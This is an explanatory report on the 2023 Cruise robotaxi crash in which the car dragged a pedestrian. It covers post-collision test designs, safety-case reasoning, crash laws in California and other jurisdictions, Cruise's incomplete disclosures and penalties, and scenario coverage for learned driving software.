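| After possible contact with a person, the car stays held, whichever side the software records as hit | Hit a soft dummy at low speed, then delete its track, change the impact label, cut the remote connection and restart the computer | No wheel turns within 30 minutes in any run |
| The car leaves the hold only on positive evidence of clear space | Place prone dummies against the front bumper, beside a rear wheel and under the body | No clearance to move in 300 runs |
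| A map error cannot end the hold | Move the lane edge on the map, delete the curb and mislabel the lane | The car stays held with every altered map |
| Clearance to move expires | Slide a dummy into the path after the remote assistant approves the move | The car cancels the move in every run |
| The car stops on unexplained wheel resistance | Creep forward with weighted adult and child dummies caught under the chassis | The car stops within 30 cm of the first resistance |
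| The car rarely holds without cause | Replay a million miles of recorded driving that contains no contact | No more than 12 holds |

The tests of tracking loss and map errors are forms of fault injection, in which engineers introduce an error to see how the system responds. They are inexpensive to run in simulation, and they matter because a car might pass a dummy test by luck. If the lidars happen to detect the dummy's arm, the car stays still and engineers don't learn what it does when tracking fails.

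The target of 300 runs comes from a short calculation. If the car wrongly cleared itself to move in 1% of such situations, the chance of 300 runs without a failure would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a car completes 300 test runs without a failure, its failure rate is below 1%, with about 95% confidence. Cruise's higher estimate was one collision of the relevant kind per 10 million miles. At a 1% failure rate, a car would move wrongly after such a collision once per billion miles, or about once every 29 years for a fleet of 950 cars that each drive 100 miles a day.

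That figure applies only if the runs resemble real collisions. Testing three places around the car, ten body positions and ten combinations of light, weather and clothing takes all 300 runs, even with only one run for each case. If people end up in an eleventh position that the sensors can't detect, the result doesn't apply to it.

The limit of 12 needless holds also allows for chance. If the true rate were one hold every 50,000 miles, a developer would see 20 in a million miles on average, and 12 or fewer only about 4% of the time. A developer who counts no more than 12 can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is lower.

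How well the resistance test limits harm depends heavily on speed. Suppose the software takes half a second to recognize the resistance and then brakes at 0.44 g, the Cruise car's average during its first stop. After first meeting resistance, the car would travel about 25 cm at 1 mph, but about 3 meters at 7.7 mph, the Cruise car's top speed while it dragged the woman. Limiting speed for the first few feet would therefore prevent more harm than modestly improving detection.

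A child is harder to detect this way. With the friction assumed earlier, dragging a 20 kg child takes about 140 newtons, the same extra force an 1,800 kg car needs to climb a 0.8% slope. Many streets that look flat are steeper than that. The requirement is a last defense, and a developer could not rely on it to detect a person.

Tests like these need not take long. According to the NHTSA recall filing, Zoox confirmed the cause of its crash, changed the software, and tested it in simulation and on vehicles within a week. It then spent about five days verifying the update through its safety clearance process. The filing does not specify whether Zoox placed dummies beside the car, how many runs it made, or what counted as a pass.

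### A fragment of the safety case

The results can support one part of a larger safety case, the claim that after possible contact with a person on a city street, the car does not start moving while anyone is under it, against it or in its path. The table breaks this claim into sub-claims. The last column lists what safety engineers call defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a sub-claim if justified.

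| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects possible contact | Low-speed impacts with dummies at the front, sides and rear | A contact too faint for any sensor, such as a cyclist leaning on a rear door |
| The car stays held until someone clears it | Fault-injection tests, and a review of every function that can drive the motor | A function that overrides the hold |
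| The car is cleared only when the space is empty | Prone-dummy tests, and trials in which remote assistants look for a hidden dummy | The software and the assistant both rely on a camera that cannot see the person |
| A mistaken movement ends before it causes severe injury | Resistance tests at creeping speed | A light body, or one that slides easily, or a wheel that runs over someone in the first 25 cm |
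| Holding does not create a greater danger | Counts of holds, their length, and second crashes | A hold in an especially dangerous place, or many cars holding at once |

It is easy to overlook the possibility that another function will override the hold that keeps a car stopped after a collision. Suppose a damaged sensor fails during the hold. A rule like Cruise's DS3 would make a car with that kind of fault pull over, so it would start moving with the person still there. A low battery can cause the same problem if the designers programmed the car to pull over in response. The review therefore has to establish that the hold takes priority over every fallback. Testing the hold and the fallbacks separately would miss the conflict.

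The claim about severe injury is the weakest of the five. A wheel that starts next to someone's chest can seriously injure them within 25 cm. The evidence can show that the car stops quickly, but not that this is enough to prevent severe injury. A safety case should therefore rely mainly on the hold and use the resistance stop to limit harm when the hold fails.

Trials of remote assistants need many scenes without a dummy, because assistants who see one in every trial learn to refuse every time. The trials also need the time pressure and poor images of a real shift.

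### Where an argument from the minimal risk condition breaks

A developer might argue more simply that the car is safe after a collision because it always reaches a minimal risk condition. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. After a collision, the car makes either a pullover or an emergency stop.
2. Both maneuvers end in a minimal risk condition.
3. A car in a minimal risk condition is less likely to crash.
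4. The car is therefore acceptably safe after a collision.

On 2 October, the first three statements were true or close to it, but the conclusion was false. The car began to pull over, came to a stable stop in the outermost lane, and was probably less likely to crash there than if it had kept driving.

The argument fails at the second step, which rests on the assumption that the drive to the stopping place is harmless. A test team could support that step by counting how often the car reaches the curb, but a run would count as a success even if the car dragged a dummy caught under its chassis the whole way.

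The argument also fails between the third and fourth steps, because reducing the risk of another crash does not protect someone the car has already hit.

In Cruise's own description, as Exponent explains it, the pullover let the car reposition itself, "if possible", to a minimal risk condition away from active traffic. In the published text, "if possible" seems to refer to whether the car can get there, and the sentence doesn't mention checking whether someone is in the way.

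A developer can fix the safety argument by having the car stay where it first stops by default, and by treating any later movement as a new hazard that needs its own evidence of safety. The minimal risk condition then describes where the car should go once it is cleared to move, but no longer justifies the movement.

### What UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 ask for

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its third edition came out on 17 March 2023, more than six months before the San Francisco crash, and added requirements on "post-incident behaviors" in sections 10.6.6 and 10.6.7 (UL, 2023). The catalog entry for UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) still lists this edition as the most recent.

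UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) describes the additions in more detail. Koopman, a member of the standard's technical committee, presented them. They include examples of safe modes for crashed vehicles left in unsafe positions, hazards from vehicle functions that activate or receive power, and procedures for handling an incident safely. A drive motor that starts while someone is under the car would plausibly count as a hazard from a function that activates. But the summary focuses more on emergency responders and wrecked vehicles than on a working car that drives away, and it does not mention a hold.

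The standard's general method may be more useful here than the new sections. The standard gives developers lists of prompts, or topics that the safety case has to consider. UL (2023) calls these lists non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add to them. A developer may exclude a difficult condition from the vehicle's operational design domain, but then has to argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk.

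In UL's example, a company that doesn't operate in snow still has to explain what the car does when it snows unexpectedly, perhaps stop in its lane, and why such stops will be rare enough. By the same reasoning, a company that considers a person under the car too unlikely to plan for would still have to show what its car does when that happens, and couldn't dismiss the case as an "insane hypothetical".

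UL 4600 covers the car's response to remote commands, but not how to ensure that people in supporting roles perform well. For the remote hold, a developer could therefore use the standard to show that the car obeys a remote assistant's refusal, but would need other evidence that the assistant would recognize a pair of legs on the screen.

UL says the standard also requires the argument to show an adequate mix of analysis, simulation, closed-course testing and road testing for the initial vehicle and for each software update. A new version of the tracking software could change which dummies the car detects, so the developer would have to repeat at least some of the prone-dummy runs. UL Standards & Engagement also expects a safety case to state its timing assumptions. For the hold, these would include how long the car waits and how old a camera image may be when someone approves a move.

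ISO/TS 5083, an international technical specification published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) summarizes it as a set of system-level principles, risk criteria and validation metrics, with monitoring after deployment. The paper recommends using it with UL 4600 because ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not sufficient for highly automated vehicles. The summary does not mention a requirement on behavior after a crash, though the specification's aims could include one, so it is unclear whether the specification addresses the post-collision phase specifically or leaves developers to identify it with general methods.

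### What developers have published

The most direct guidance comes from an industry group, AVSC, whose best practice of March 2025 recommends ways to decide what the vehicle should do immediately after a crash and to evaluate the result. It identifies three dependencies that affect the vehicle's behavior and gives scenarios for each. Its purpose is close to that of the state model above. The best practice's published summary gives no pass criterion and does not mention a person under the vehicle.

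AVSC also intends its December 2025 taxonomy of stopped conditions to give companies common terms. Without them, one company might use "stopped" to mean a pause in a maneuver and another might use it to mean a latched hold, and a regulator who reads both safety cases could confuse the two.

Individual developers' criteria are harder to find. Zoox's filing shows that in May 2025 the company reviewed the software update through a safety clearance process and a safety committee, but it doesn't describe the process or give the committee's criteria. It is unclear whether any developer's safety framework from 2025 or 2026 sets a measurable requirement for vehicle movement after contact with a person.

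### The limits of the method

STPA lists the ways a command can go wrong, but analysts have to think of the situations themselves. A team working in 2021, with complaints about blocked streets in mind, could have written "given when another car is approaching" in the first row and stopped there, and the table would have looked complete. Filling in the table is much easier after two crashes, so the example above is weak evidence that STPA would have found the hazard in advance.

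Developers can rely less on one team's imagination by bringing in people who have seen other crashes. Paramedics and tow-truck drivers, for example, know how people end up under cars. Public recall filings and UL's prompt lists also help, although the lists only include hazards that somebody has already thought of.

The method also gives no probabilities. Its table lists both a dragged pedestrian and a blocked ambulance without showing which is more likely, so the developer needs crash data and estimates from other sources to decide how long a hold should last.

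As analysts think of more situations, they tend to find more reasons for a robotaxi to stay stopped. Koopman and Widen (2024) note that a robotaxi that stops in place to reduce its own crash risk can increase the risk to society by obstructing emergency responders. They see this as a reason to revise the definitions of safety in current standards, including UL 4600. A safety case that counts only collisions would leave out the risk created by obstructing responders.

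Suppose a cautious team adds five triggers for a hold: an unexplained jolt, a scraping sound, a slap on the door, a slipping wheel and a pedestrian lost from view. If each trigger fires falsely once every 10,000 miles, together they stop a car without cause once every 2,000 miles. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would make 225 needless holds a day. If each hold lasted 260 seconds, the slow case for remote confirmation, the cars would block lanes for a total of about 16 hours a day.

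Real crashes are far less common. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analyzed 1,493 crashes reported to NHTSA from the whole US industry between 2021 and 2025, or roughly one a day. In each, an ADS had been engaged during the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies do not have to report every light contact, so the number of real contacts is higher, but most of the 225 holds would still be false.

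Those false holds would also make the human check less reliable, because an assistant who has cleared hundreds of empty scenes will expect the next one to be empty and may approve it after a glance. Beyond some point, adding triggers makes the car more likely to move with someone underneath. A better design would combine the signals, so that a scrape or a slipping wheel leads to a long hold only when the car has also recorded a jolt or recently lost track of a person nearby.

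## What does the law require after a crash when nobody is driving?

A developer that builds a hold like this does so mostly by choice. Traffic law has long required drivers to stop after a crash and stay at the scene, but a car can do both and still hurt someone. In San Francisco, the Cruise car stayed at the scene but dragged the woman. The Nissan driver broke the law by fleeing.

### A driver's duties in California

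Section 20001 of the California Vehicle Code required the Nissan driver to stop. Under that section, a driver in an accident that injures someone else must "immediately stop the vehicle at the scene of the accident". A driver who doesn't can face jail or prison, a fine of $1,000 to $10,000, or both.

Section 20003 requires the driver to give a name, an address and the car's registration number. The driver must also give anyone injured "reasonable assistance", which includes arranging a trip to the hospital when someone clearly needs one. Another section gives the driver 24 hours to report the accident to the police.

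These duties are written for a human driver. For an autonomous vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat, the Vehicle Code defines the "operator" as whoever causes the technology to engage. At a robotaxi company, that could be a dispatcher or the company itself, and it is unclear whether a court would hold either to a driver's duties.

California has filled part of this gap by requiring manufacturers to make certain certifications before they deploy driverless cars commercially. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the state revised in 2026, lists the current requirements.

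| Duty | Human driver | Driverless car under the 2026 deployment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Immediately, at the scene | The manufacturer certifies that the ADS follows the Vehicle Code when driving |
| Stay | At least until the driver has helped and given their details | Same certification |
| Help | Reasonable assistance to anyone injured | Nobody named |
| Identify | Name, address and registration number | The car can display or transmit the owner's or operator's details |
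| Call | As part of reasonable assistance | Nobody named |
| Report | To the police within 24 hours | The manufacturer sends its federal crash report to the DMV |

The 2026 rules make it easier for emergency responders to reach a robotaxi company, but do not require the company to contact them. This matters because Koopman found no sign that Cruise contacted the emergency services on 2 October.

The certification on obeying the Vehicle Code has an exception for when breaking a rule is necessary to enhance the safety of the car's occupants or other road users. The exception makes sense for a car on a railway crossing. But a designer could also use it to justify leaving a traffic lane after a collision, since Cruise described its pullover as a way to avoid further safety problems on the road.

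### How three other states assign the duties

Texas, Florida and North Carolina have written driverless cars into their crash laws, each in a different way.

Under a 2017 Texas law, the automated vehicle or any human operator has to follow the state's ordinary rules for accidents. The same law treated the owner of the automated driving system as the operator when judging compliance with traffic law.

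Florida waives the duty to give information and render aid if the vehicle's owner, or someone acting for the owner, promptly reports the crash to the police, or if the vehicle can alert the police itself.

North Carolina's law is stricter. The vehicle or its operator must contact the police promptly and call for medical assistance if appropriate. After a crash serious enough to require a police report, the car must remain at the scene until the other parties have its registration and insurance details and an officer authorizes its removal. Of the three states, only North Carolina clearly gives someone outside the company the power to decide when the car can leave.

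But even North Carolina's rule is about remaining at the scene. A car that drives 20 feet to the curb and waits there for an officer has arguably complied, whether or not someone was under it as it moved.

### Why the law treats injury differently

Under section 20002 of the California Vehicle Code, a driver in a crash that damages only property must stop at the nearest location that will not impede traffic or endanger other motorists. Section 20001, which covers crashes that injure someone, has no instruction to clear the lane. German traffic rules similarly require drivers to move aside without delay when the damage is minor.

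Cruise's protocol similarly distinguished milder collisions from more severe ones. On 2 October, because the impact was mislabeled, the software in effect applied the rule for property damage to a crash in which a person was badly injured.

The argument that the car violated section 20001 by pulling over instead of remaining stopped is weak. In *People v. Martinez* (2017), as quoted by the legal research company Alexi, the California Supreme Court said the offense is "more accurately described as fleeing the scene of an injury accident". The Cruise car stopped within two seconds, moved a short distance, and then stayed.

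### California's rules in late 2026

On 24 October 2023, Cruise wrote in a blog post that its cars were designed to achieve a minimal risk condition after a collision, and that California regulations required this. The post is attached to Kong (2023), *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, a sworn statement by an analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission.

Cruise's claim seems to stretch the regulations. The DMV's deployment rules require a manufacturer to describe how the car comes to a complete stop when its automated driving technology fails in a way that endangers people. The description must include how the car moves a safe distance from the travel lanes, and the current version adds "to the extent practicable". The passage is about failures of the technology, and Exponent found no such failure before the pullover.

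On 28 April, the DMV announced a broad revision of its rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Several of the changes affect what happens after a crash.

The DMV can now refuse a permit if a company's cars pose "an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury", and it must be satisfied that there is no such risk before it approves an application. The phrase "exacerbating injury" directly covers secondary harm, such as dragging someone the car has already hit. It doesn't specify what a car should do after a collision, but it gives the DMV a clear reason to ask the company what its cars will do.

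The DMV can also suspend an existing permit on this ground, normally after 30 days' notice. It now has to find an "imminent hazard" to suspend one immediately because of how the cars perform. In 2023, it only had to determine that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation". A company could therefore argue that a single rare crash no longer justifies an immediate suspension. The DMV can now also impose milder restrictions, such as reducing the fleet, shortening operating hours or requiring a safety driver in each car.

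Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials at the scene must be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds through the car's voice device. The company must also have staff who can immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as an official directs. The rules join these abilities with "or", so it is not entirely clear whether a company must offer all three.

Responders in San Francisco had to ask several times for the car to stay parked, so this rule addresses a real problem. It could not have prevented the dragging, which ended less than nine seconds after the impact, because it does not require the car to stay still before responders arrive.

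Manufacturers now have to describe their safety case when they apply to deploy. The DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it does not prescribe a safety standard because no single overarching one exists for automated driving systems. It wants manufacturers to explain which standards and methods they used and how the evidence supports their argument, but it does not ask for all the evidence.

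Under these flexible deployment rules, a manufacturer does not have to claim specifically that its car will stay still after a collision when someone may be underneath. It could describe an otherwise thorough safety case that omits this hazard, and the DMV might not notice without seeing the hazard log. The department can ask for more information and consult outside experts, so catching the omission depends largely on whether its reviewers think to ask about the hazard.

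### Notices of noncompliance

When a car has no driver to ticket, police officers in California can issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, which section 38752 of the Vehicle Code defines as a notice identifying an alleged violation. They have been able to do so since 1 July 2026.

The manufacturer normally has 72 hours to send a notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving endangered others. The deployment rules attach no fine to a notice, and under the California Vehicle Code, a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe. The manufacturer can also contest it. A notice therefore mainly brings an incident to the DMV's attention.

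The notice might not have helped much after the San Francisco crash. The California DMV says it is for an officer who "observes" an alleged violation, and officers arrived only after the car had stopped dragging the woman. They would also have had to identify a traffic law that the pullover broke, and it is far from obvious that there was one.

The notice could be more useful in a case like the Zoox crash if an officer saw a robotaxi drive away from someone on the ground. The DMV could then request video of the encounter and data on the car's braking and steering commands.

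### International rules

UN News reported that the UN's vehicle forum adopted its regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, but it is not yet binding. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft. It will become UN Regulation No. 185 unless more than one-fifth of the parties to a 1958 agreement on vehicle rules object by the end of January 2027. The United States is not a party to that agreement.

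The draft's paragraph on behavior after a collision normally requires the ADS's operational state to be verified before the vehicle moves again, according to a proposed clarification listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal would spell out an exception for when the vehicle needs to be moved sooner. It would also allow an appropriate user to take control, and clarify that a road safety agent, presumably someone such as a police officer, may drive the vehicle manually.

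Checking the ADS is useful after a crash that may have broken a sensor, but the Cruise car would probably have passed such a check on 2 October because its equipment was working. The exception could also cause trouble if a developer treats a blocked traffic lane as a "need" to move. For a car that may have hit a person, the regulation or its guidance would have to limit the exception to dangers such as fire or an approaching train.

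The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It requires a vehicle to stop after an accident and then aim for a minimal risk condition, which closely matches what the Cruise car did. A vehicle could follow this sequence and still drag someone, unless its manufacturer interprets "minimal risk" to include the risk to a person under the car.

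Germany's Road Traffic Act defines the minimal risk condition as one in which the vehicle has stopped in the safest possible place and, with due regard to traffic, gives the greatest possible safety to occupants, other road users and third parties. A car that drags someone to reach the curb can hardly meet that definition. The law also requires a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve maneuvers it proposes.

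Japan assigns more of the driver's duties to named people. Since April 2023, a company that runs driverless vehicles under a permit has had to appoint a supervisor, who must notify the fire service, send someone to the scene and report to the police after an accident. These requirements cover the duties to help and to call for help, which California's deployment rules leave unassigned, but they cannot control what the car does in the first two seconds after a crash.

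Under the general standard in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. For vehicles with nobody in charge on board, the Act provides for licensed operators and leaves their detailed duties to later regulations.

| Rules | What they require after a collision | Who can release or move the car | Status |
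|---|---|---|---|
| California deployment rules | No specific rule on staying still | Remote staff, who must be able to act on responders' directions | Adopted April 2026; responder rules apply from July 2026 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Verify that the ADS works before moving, with an exception | An appropriate user or a road safety agent, under the proposed guidance | Draft; objection period ends January 2027 |
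| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Stop, then aim for a minimal risk condition | The car's own checks can be enough to resume | Adopted August 2022; consolidated version dated March 2026 |
| German Road Traffic Act | General duty to reach a minimal risk condition when the car cannot continue lawfully | Technical supervisor can approve maneuvers or deactivate the car | In force since July 2021 |
| Japanese Road Traffic Act | Supervisor alerts the fire service and police and sends staff | Company staff take safety measures at the scene | In force since April 2023 |
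| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | General standard of a careful and competent driver | Left to later regulations | Became law May 2024; full implementation planned for 2027 |

None of these rules explicitly requires a car to establish that nobody is underneath before it moves.

### Crash reports and federal standards

U.S. federal law does more to make companies report crashes than to control how their cars behave afterward. NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged at the time or shortly before.

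When the San Francisco crash happened, companies had one day to send a first report on a serious crash and ten days to update it. NHTSA relaxed the schedule in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to the hospital, involves a vulnerable road user or meets certain other criteria. They report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage exceeds $1,000.

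Five days gives a company time to review its recordings, so its first report can be more complete than one written overnight. But regulators could go several days without knowing that a whole fleet has a dangerous defect.

California bases its crash reporting on the federal order. The state's older rule, Section 227.48 of the California Code of Regulations, required a report within 10 days but covered only vehicles under testing permits. Companies with commercial deployments must now give the DMV the full federal report, even if the public version is redacted. If NHTSA rescinds its order, the June 2025 requirements will still apply in California.

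California requires each car to have a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but it sets no minimum for the time afterward. The Cruise car began dragging the woman 1.83 seconds after it hit her, so a recorder that stopped at impact could meet the rule and capture none of the pullover. The DMV can request additional video, but only if the company has kept it. Requiring 30 seconds of data after the final stop as well would be a simple improvement.

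NHTSA can also get much more information through an investigation than through routine reports. In its inquiry into Cruise, it analyzed 2,759 reports that the company had identified on how its cars avoided pedestrians and behaved after collisions. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five involved a collision, and three of those caused an injury.

There still appears to be no binding federal standard for how competently an ADS has to drive, before or after a crash. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national program for automated vehicles. A paper the agency submitted for an October 2026 UN working session, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes "Post-Crash Behavior" among its potential chapters. NHTSA's 2016 and 2017 guidance had a heading on the same subject, so the topic is under discussion again, though still far from becoming a rule.

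### What Cruise told regulators

Reporting rules work only if companies include the important facts. By 3:45 am on 3 October, about six hours after the crash, a Cruise director had told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. But Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA.

That same day, a Cruise manager called Kong at the utilities commission. According to her declaration, he told her that the car had immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance. He did not mention the pullover or offer her any video.

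Cruise also met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol on 3 October. The DMV states in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the video it saw ended at the car's initial stop, that Cruise did not disclose any further movement, and that the department learned of it from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably tried to show the full video, but that a poor internet connection had interfered. Whichever account is right, Cruise's staff disclosed the most serious fact about the crash poorly, because they did not describe the dragging in words and left the regulators to notice it.

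On 6 October, Forbes quoted the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors as saying that first responders had told him the car dragged the woman 20 feet (Mission Local, 2023). Cruise declined to comment. At a meeting on 11 October, DMV staff told the utilities commission that they were trying to get a longer video. The DMV received it two days later.

Kong met Cruise again on 18 October and asked if there was any other relevant information about the crash. The manager replied that Cruise would send a video in response to the commission's data request, but again did not mention the dragging. This omission is harder to attribute to confusion right after the crash, because 16 days had passed and the DMV already had the footage.

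On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit immediately, on two grounds:

- **The cars were unsafe.** The pullover indicated that they "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a pedestrian was involved.
- **Cruise had misrepresented safety information.** The DMV based this on the company's failure to disclose the pullover at the meeting on 3 October.

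The California DMV also suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing, again citing the omission. Either of the two grounds would have been enough under the rules, so full disclosure might not have prevented the suspension. But it would have let the DMV judge the danger from the start. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road for three weeks after the crash, running the same software as the car that dragged the woman.

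The day the DMV suspended its permits, Cruise said in its blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the utilities commission and NHTSA, "including the full video". Kong called this inaccurate, because the commission had received the video only after requesting it, more than two weeks after the crash.

### The penalties

| Date | Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
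| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of driverless permits | Unsafe performance and failure to disclose the pullover |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | US Attorney's Office | $500,000 and deferred prosecution | False report to NHTSA |

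The three payments total about $2.1 million, well below the woman's reported settlement, and all three were for what Cruise told regulators. The DMV suspension was the only official sanction based even partly on the car's movement. It did far more damage to Cruise than the fines because it stopped the company's driverless business in California.

It is still partly disputed whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and its parent company, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead. Cruise later admitted in its agreement with prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The admission deserves more weight than the firm's conclusion because Cruise and its parent had hired the firm, although a company may also accept such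 an agreement to avoid a trial.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offense for companies to give false safety information about automated vehicles or to withhold required information. Under such a law, prosecutors would not need to argue over whether playing a video counts as disclosure if a company had withheld information it was required to provide.

### The missing duty not to move

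A driverless car can drag someone to the curb and still stop, remain at the scene, identify its owner and wait for the police. The ordinary crash duties do not cover this case well because lawmakers wrote them out of concern about drivers who flee. Lawmakers could assume that a driver who stayed would not knowingly drive with a person under the car, and that the criminal law would deal with one who did.

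That assumption fails for an ADS because the software may not register that anyone is there. Most criminal offenses depend on what a driver knew or how carelessly they behaved, and software has no state of mind. A prosecutor would have to look at the engineers and managers who designed the maneuver, possibly years earlier. The law therefore needs to apply to the design before the car is on the road.

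General standards of competence may be better than the specific rules on collisions at stopping a car from driving on after it hits what may be a person. Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without finding out what the car had hit. A regulator applying the UK's standard, or the UN draft's requirement to match a competent human driver, could therefore reject a car that pulls over without finding out. But a regulator that thinks to test only merging, braking and yielding could approve the car without checking what it does after a collision.

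California's test of "exacerbating injury" comes closest to describing the hazard, and Germany's definition of the minimal risk condition comes closest to ruling out the maneuver, but neither specifies what evidence a car needs before it moves. A short rule could require a car that has hit what may be a person to stay still until the company can establish that nobody is under it, against it or in its path, unless staying still is clearly more dangerous.

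Developers may object that such a rule would leave cars blocking traffic. Regulators could limit the disruption by requiring the company to respond within a set time. California already requires companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. It could set the same limit for responding when a car reports that it may have hit someone.

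## What does the case show about scenario coverage for learned driving systems?

Developers and regulators both test driverless cars against lists of situations. Scenario coverage is how much of what a car could encounter on the road is included in the situations used to analyze and test it. Gaps in coverage are a particular worry for software that learns from examples, because engineers cannot tell from a neural network's code what it will do in a situation missing from its training data. The part of the software that made the car pull over in the San Francisco crash was probably not a neural network, even though the crash looks like an example of this problem.

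### Which parts of the Cruise system were learned?

Exponent describes Cruise's prediction software as "end-to-end deep learning-based", which means a neural network learned from examples how people and vehicles tend to move. "End-to-end" applies only to prediction here. The network used tracked objects and their surroundings to predict likely paths, and separate planning software decided what the car did.

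The software that responded to collisions seems to have worked differently. The table gives the likely split.

| Part of the system | How it worked | Result on 2 October |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing and tracking objects | Probably learned, at least in part | Lost the woman's position |
| Predicting movement | Learned | Did not predict that she would re-enter the car's lane |
| Detecting a collision | Compared sensor data with a varying threshold | Correct |
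| Locating the impact | Looked up the tracks from just before it | Side instead of front |
| Choosing a response | Ranked severity, apparently by fixed rules | Pullover |
| Finding a place to stop | Apparently fixed criteria and a stored map | Rejected the lane the car was already in |

Cruise redacted most of the description of its perception software and several inputs to the collision detector, so some parts that look fixed may have had learned components.

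On this reading, an uncertain estimate, probably from learned software, fed a rule that did not account for the uncertainty. The case is weak evidence about neural networks alone, because the car's shape created the lidars' blind zone and a hand-written tracker would have had the same few detections of one leg. The same learned software would not have caused the dragging if the rule had kept the car still after any contact with a possible person.

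Machine learning is more relevant to what happened before the impact than after it. Koopman attributes the car's acceleration toward the crosswalk to the learned prediction that the pedestrian would be gone by the time the car arrived.

Fixed rules are easier to test than neural networks, but a full set of tests can still miss the danger. Cruise's protocol sorted objects into two categories and impacts by which of the vehicle's four sides was hit, which gives eight combinations if severity is ignored. An engineer could confirm that all eight produce the intended response and report 100% coverage.

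In the crash, the software recorded a frontal impact as a side impact. To cover such errors, the engineer has to pair each true side with each recorded side. For the two object categories, that gives 32 combinations, and the recorded side is wrong in 24 of them.

### Coverage of a list and completeness of the list

Coverage is the share of a known list of situations that somebody has recorded or tested. Completeness is whether that list includes everything important. A developer can express coverage as a percentage, but not completeness, because nobody knows how many situations a complete list would contain.

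To build a scenario database, researchers record traffic and sort it into categories such as "cut-in", in which another car moves into the lane just ahead. Testers then vary the speeds and distances to create test cases. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) defines coverage as the number of scenario classes observed divided by the number in the scenario model. The people who built the model chose its classes, so a class they forgot cannot lower the score.

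De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, tried several measures on more than 200,000 scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. One measure requires a minimum number of examples for every combination of a category and a tag, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". Examples beyond the minimum do not count. Suppose a database needs ten examples of each of four combinations and contains 500, 40, 10 and 4. Its coverage is

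(10 + 10 + 10 + 4) ÷ 40 = 85%

A large surplus of examples in one combination does not make up for a shortage in another, which is sensible. With ten categories, 18 tags and a minimum of ten examples, the highD scenarios reached 100% coverage. None of the ten categories is a collision. That is reasonable for a study of ordinary motorway traffic, but it means a database can have full coverage without containing any crashes.

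De Gelder and his co-authors also measured what share of the recorded time belongs to at least one scenario, and found that about 75% does. They point out that adding one category, for a car with no vehicle ahead, would raise this to 100%. They also warn that very broad categories, such as "driving on motorway", can produce full coverage while leaving out important details. They treat completeness as a separate question, about omissions in the data, and leave measuring it to future research.

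*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, found that when researchers group traffic scenarios automatically, coverage still depends on whether they chose a complete set of features to describe each scenario. If no feature records whether a person is touching the car, the computer cannot form a category for that contact.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

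In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) assume that it is always possible to find a new type of scenario on real roads, so testers need a rule for when to stop looking. The paper bases its rule on the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets someone has to buy to get every coupon in a set.

If a category makes up a share *p* of all traffic, the chance that *n* random samples all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After about 3,000 samples, a tester can therefore be 95% confident of having seen any particular category that makes up at least 0.1% of traffic.

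The answer changes when the tester also wants to see every category already on the list. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, used a neural network to sort highD traffic into different numbers of categories. They then added an imaginary unseen category and simulated how many samples it would take to find everything with 95% confidence:

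| Share of the unseen category | 64 known categories | 128 known categories | 253 known categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 0.01% | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 0.001% | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

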